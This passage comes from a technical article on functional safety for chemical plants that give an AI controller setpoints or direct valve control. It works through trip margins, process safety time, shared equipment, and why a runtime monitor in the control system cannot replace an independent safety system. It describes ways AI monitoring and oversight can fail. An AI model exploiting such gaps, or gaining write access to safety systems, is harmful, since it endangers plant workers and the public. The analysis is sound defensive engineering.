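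Moving several valves at once can bring the plant to a trip even faster. Suppose the acetone plant's reflux drum holds 28 kmol, the middle of its setpoint range. If the product valve, which normally lets out 73.2 kmol per hour, closes, the drum reaches its high trip in about 14 minutes. If the reflux valve, which normally lets out 80 kmol per hour, closes too, and vapour keeps condensing at the same rate, the drum reaches the trip in about 7 minutes.

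Long operation close to a limit raises the demand rate without any single bad command. Suppose a temperature fluctuates around its target with a normal distribution, a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 K and one upward swing through the target per hour. The frequency with which it crosses a trip $m$ kelvin above the target is then

$$\nu = \nu_0\, e^{-m^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\nu_0$ is the frequency of the upward swings, here 8,760 a year. With a margin of 10 K, this gives one demand in about 30 years. With 8 K it gives three a year. Real fluctuations rarely follow a normal distribution so far from the mean, so the exact numbers mean little, but the steepness is realistic. An AI system that saves energy by operating 2 K closer to a limit may consume most of the plant's protection.

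An AI controller can run a plant close to a trip point whether it changes setpoints or actuates equipment directly, because the most profitable operating point is often near a limit. This is easier to prevent when the AI changes setpoints, since the upper end of the permitted range fixes the margin. The guidance to the standard requires trip points to lie outside the normal operating range. If an AI system widens that range, engineers should restore the gap by restricting the AI system, because raising the trip point would leave less time before the hazard.

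An AI system can also reduce demands on the safety system, as the fall in plant stops in *OperAItor* suggests. But it may prevent some kinds of demand and cause others, so a plant should not count on a reduction when sizing its safety functions until there is enough operating experience.

### Process safety time

A safety function that works can still act too late. Process safety time is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did nothing. This period is a property of the plant, and the safety function has to detect the problem and finish its action within that time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition published by an association of equipment users, adds that the response must be fast enough under worst-case conditions.

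PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides this period at the point when the plant reaches the trip point. Until then, an operator, a runtime monitor or the AI system itself can still correct the problem. The safety function has only the time that remains after the trip point is reached.

Suppose the acetone reactor could be damaged at 352 K, 4 K above its trip. With full heating, it reaches the trip after 5.7 minutes and the damaging temperature 112 seconds later. If the safety function takes 90 seconds to stop the temperature rise, including delays from the sensor, logic, valve and heat already in the jacket, it succeeds with 22 seconds to spare. Now suppose an AI system also closes the feed valve, which removes cold liquid that was absorbing heat, and the reactor warms twice as fast. It reaches the damaging temperature 56 seconds after the trip, before the safety function can stop the rise.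 The reactor is damaged even though every component of the safety function works, so in this situation the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is effectively 1.

Direct actuation can therefore shorten the time both before and after the trip, because no loop reduces the heating as the temperature rises.

Direct actuation has less of a disadvantage if the heating valve could already fail open. A valve that sticks fully open warms the reactor as fast as one that an AI system commands fully open, and engineers should have designed the safety function for that case. Direct actuation shortens the design time only if it causes a worse event than the failures in the study, such as one involving both the heating and feed valves.

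### Shared sensors and valves

All these calculations assume that the event creating the demand does not also disable the safety function. Shared equipment breaks that assumption. The guidance to the standard describes a level sensor that serves both a level controller and a high-level trip. If the sensor fails low, the controller opens the inlet valve to raise the level. The vessel fills, but the trip uses the same low reading and never activates.

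A shared valve has the same effect. Suppose a heating valve sticks open once in 50 years. If a separate shut-off valve gives the safety function a PFD of 0.001, the reactor overheats from this cause once in 50,000 years. If the safety function relies on closing the stuck valve, the reactor overheats once in 50 years. The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows such sharing only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. According to the guidance, a single shared sensor or valve rarely meets even SIL 1.

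In the acetone plant, the pressure controller and the safety functions share a hydrogen vent that can stick at 20%, but the safety functions also open a separate blowdown valve, which can relieve pressure if the vent sticks. Similarly, emergency cooling still has an effect if the heater is jammed on.

Sharing a valve between the controller and the safety system matters more under direct actuation if the AI system moves the valve much more often than a loop or an operator did, because wear can then make the valve less likely to close when the safety system signals it to. Under either arrangement, the safety system's command to a shared valve should override any command from the controller. The guidance describes a common way to do this, in which the safety system operates a solenoid valve that directly cuts off the actuator's power, typically downstream of the device that carries out the controller's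 commands.

A safety system with three sensors can usefully pass their readings to the control system through isolators, which stop electrical faults from travelling back. The controller can then use the middle reading, so one bad sensor does not cause a demand on the safety system. An AI system could benefit from these readings in the same way, but it should not be able to write anything to the safety system. The safety system must still work if one of the sensors fails.

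Separate devices can also fail together. Two sensors from different manufacturers may clog at the same time if they connect to the same dirty pipe. An AI system adds another shared source of failure if the company uses one computer model of the plant to train it, check its commands and choose the trip points.

### Why a runtime monitor does not replace the safety system

A runtime monitor often acts earlier than a trip and keeps the plant running. It can use the whole state of the plant, while a typical trip compares one measurement with a fixed limit. But these advantages depend on a model and many measurements, any of which may be wrong.

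If the monitor runs in the control system, it usually shares that system's computer, sensors and valves. A biased temperature sensor can cause the AI system to overheat a reactor and the monitor to approve it. If the computer freezes, the monitor can stop while the last command keeps a valve open. A backup computer helps only if the system detects the failure and switches over, which is why the 2016 edition does not count a hot backup controller as independent of the primary one.

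Suppose an AI system sends ten dangerous commands a year and tests suggest that the monitor stops 99% of them. The safety function may then actually face only one demand every ten years. But if the monitor is part of the basic process control system (BPCS), engineers may claim at most a tenfold reduction, so they must design the safety function for one demand a year. If the AI system's commands also pass through the BPCS, a cautious study would treat the AI system's errors as BPCS failures. The monitor would then count as the one protective layer that the rule allows in the BPCS, so engineers could not also count an operator alarm there.

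A company can claim more risk reduction from the monitor only if it designs and manages it to IEC 61511, as it would a safety function. That would be realistic for a short program that compares the reading from a separate level sensor with a threshold and closes a separate valve, but much harder for software that simulates the next 30 minutes of plant operation.

### Coordinating control with the safety system

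The controller can take the safety system's actions into account without compromising that system's independence. When a high-pressure trip stops the heating in the acetone plant, the reactor cools and the temperature loop increases its heating command, which the safety system blocks. According to the loop's published equations, its integral term can keep growing until the command reaches full heating. Unless the loop resets first, it may apply that command as soon as someone resets the trip, and drive the plant towards another trip. An AI system that interpreted the falling temperature as a disturbance could make the same mistake by raising the setpoint or opening the valve.

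Wu and Christofides observe that plants have traditionally designed controllers and safety systems separately. In *Process Operational Safety and Cybersecurity*, they develop predictive controllers that are coordinated with the safety system. In one method, the controller takes into account thresholds on a "Safeness Index", a function of the plant's state. Such an index can show that a moderately high temperature is dangerous in combination with a high concentration, which separate limits on each variable would miss. Another method combines a Lyapunov function with a barrier function, both of which are also used to describe recoverable regions.

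The simulated cases include a runaway reaction involving methyl isocyanate, high pressure in a flash drum and an ammonia process. The research is meant to improve safety and avoid unnecessary alarms, so it directly addresses the demand rate. It uses model-based predictive controllers, some with learned plant models, and its safety proofs depend on those models. It would not justify a weaker SIS for a plant whose AI controller has no such proof.

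For an AI system, this idea is mostly useful as a one-way signal. The safety system can report which functions are active and which valves it has taken over, so the controller can stop acting against them and wait for a controlled restart. The first edition of the standard permits exchanging operating information as long as this does not compromise the safety system. If the AI system could send a signal back to delay a trip or move its threshold because its model predicted a recovery, the protection would depend on the system it is meant to protect against.

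### Does an unchanged safety system make any AI acceptable?

A supplier might argue that it should not matter whether a PI loop, a neural network or a language model operates the valves, because the designers of the plant's safety system assumed that controllers, sensors and operators could all fail. ENEOS Materials kept its interlocks when it gave an AI system control of two valves. Koelemij, who is wary of giving AI systems authority, also wants protection that works when the AI system is wrong.

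Safety functions do not depend on the AI system's intentions or reasoning, but designers chose them for particular events, each with an assumed frequency and a limited time to respond. The acetone plant's eleven functions monitor the reactor's temperature and pressure, the column's pressure, and liquid at four places. None monitors composition, so if an AI system found a permitted way to make a dangerous mixture at normal temperatures and pressures, no function would act.

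A hazard study that assumes worst-case valve positions already covers much of direct actuation. In such a study, engineers work out what happens if a valve is fully open or fully closed, whatever the cause. If a trip and emergency cooling protect the reactor in time when the heating valve is fully open, they also protect it when an AI system opens the valve. Giving an AI system direct control of a single valve whose failures engineers have studied thoroughly may therefore require little new protection.

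The reply is weaker for several valves. Suppose each of two valves fails open once in ten years and staff need eight hours to put it right. If the failures are independent, both valves are open together with a frequency of

$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times \frac{8}{8{,}760} \approx 0.000018 \text{ per year},$$

or once in 55,000 years. A study could reasonably disregard that. If one AI system commands both valves and makes a serious mistake once in ten years, it could open both about 5,500 times as often. A failed control computer might do the same, so some studies will already include the combination, but engineers have to check.

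The consequences can extend beyond the unit that the AI system controls. According to the guidance, companies do not always size flare pipes for every vessel to release gas at once. The first edition of the standard requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but hazardous together. An AI system that controlled valves in several units could cause such a combination. One that wrote setpoints could also push several units in the same direction, though the range limits should keep each unit below its relief pressure.

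Two valves have four combinations of fully open and fully closed, so engineers can examine them all. Eight valves have 256, which engineers can still test in a simulator. But extreme positions are not always the most dangerous. Moving a valve back and forth at a plant's resonant frequency can cause larger swings than holding it open, and an intermediate flow can create a flammable mixture when a higher or lower flow would not.

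Worst-case positions also do not determine how often the event happens. If the study assumed that the heating valve would fail open once in ten years, the trip may be fast enough to handle an AI system's mistakes but not reliable enough for how often they occur. The 2016 edition requires companies to identify changes that affect the safety system, such as a BPCS redesign. Adding an AI controller should therefore trigger a review even if nobody changes a trip. The guidance also recommends comparing actual demands with the assumed rate, and adjusting the SIL if necessary. If the true rate were one in ten years, the chance of two or more demands in the first year would be about 0.5%. Two demands in that year would therefore be a strong reason to suspend the AI system until engineers had explained them.
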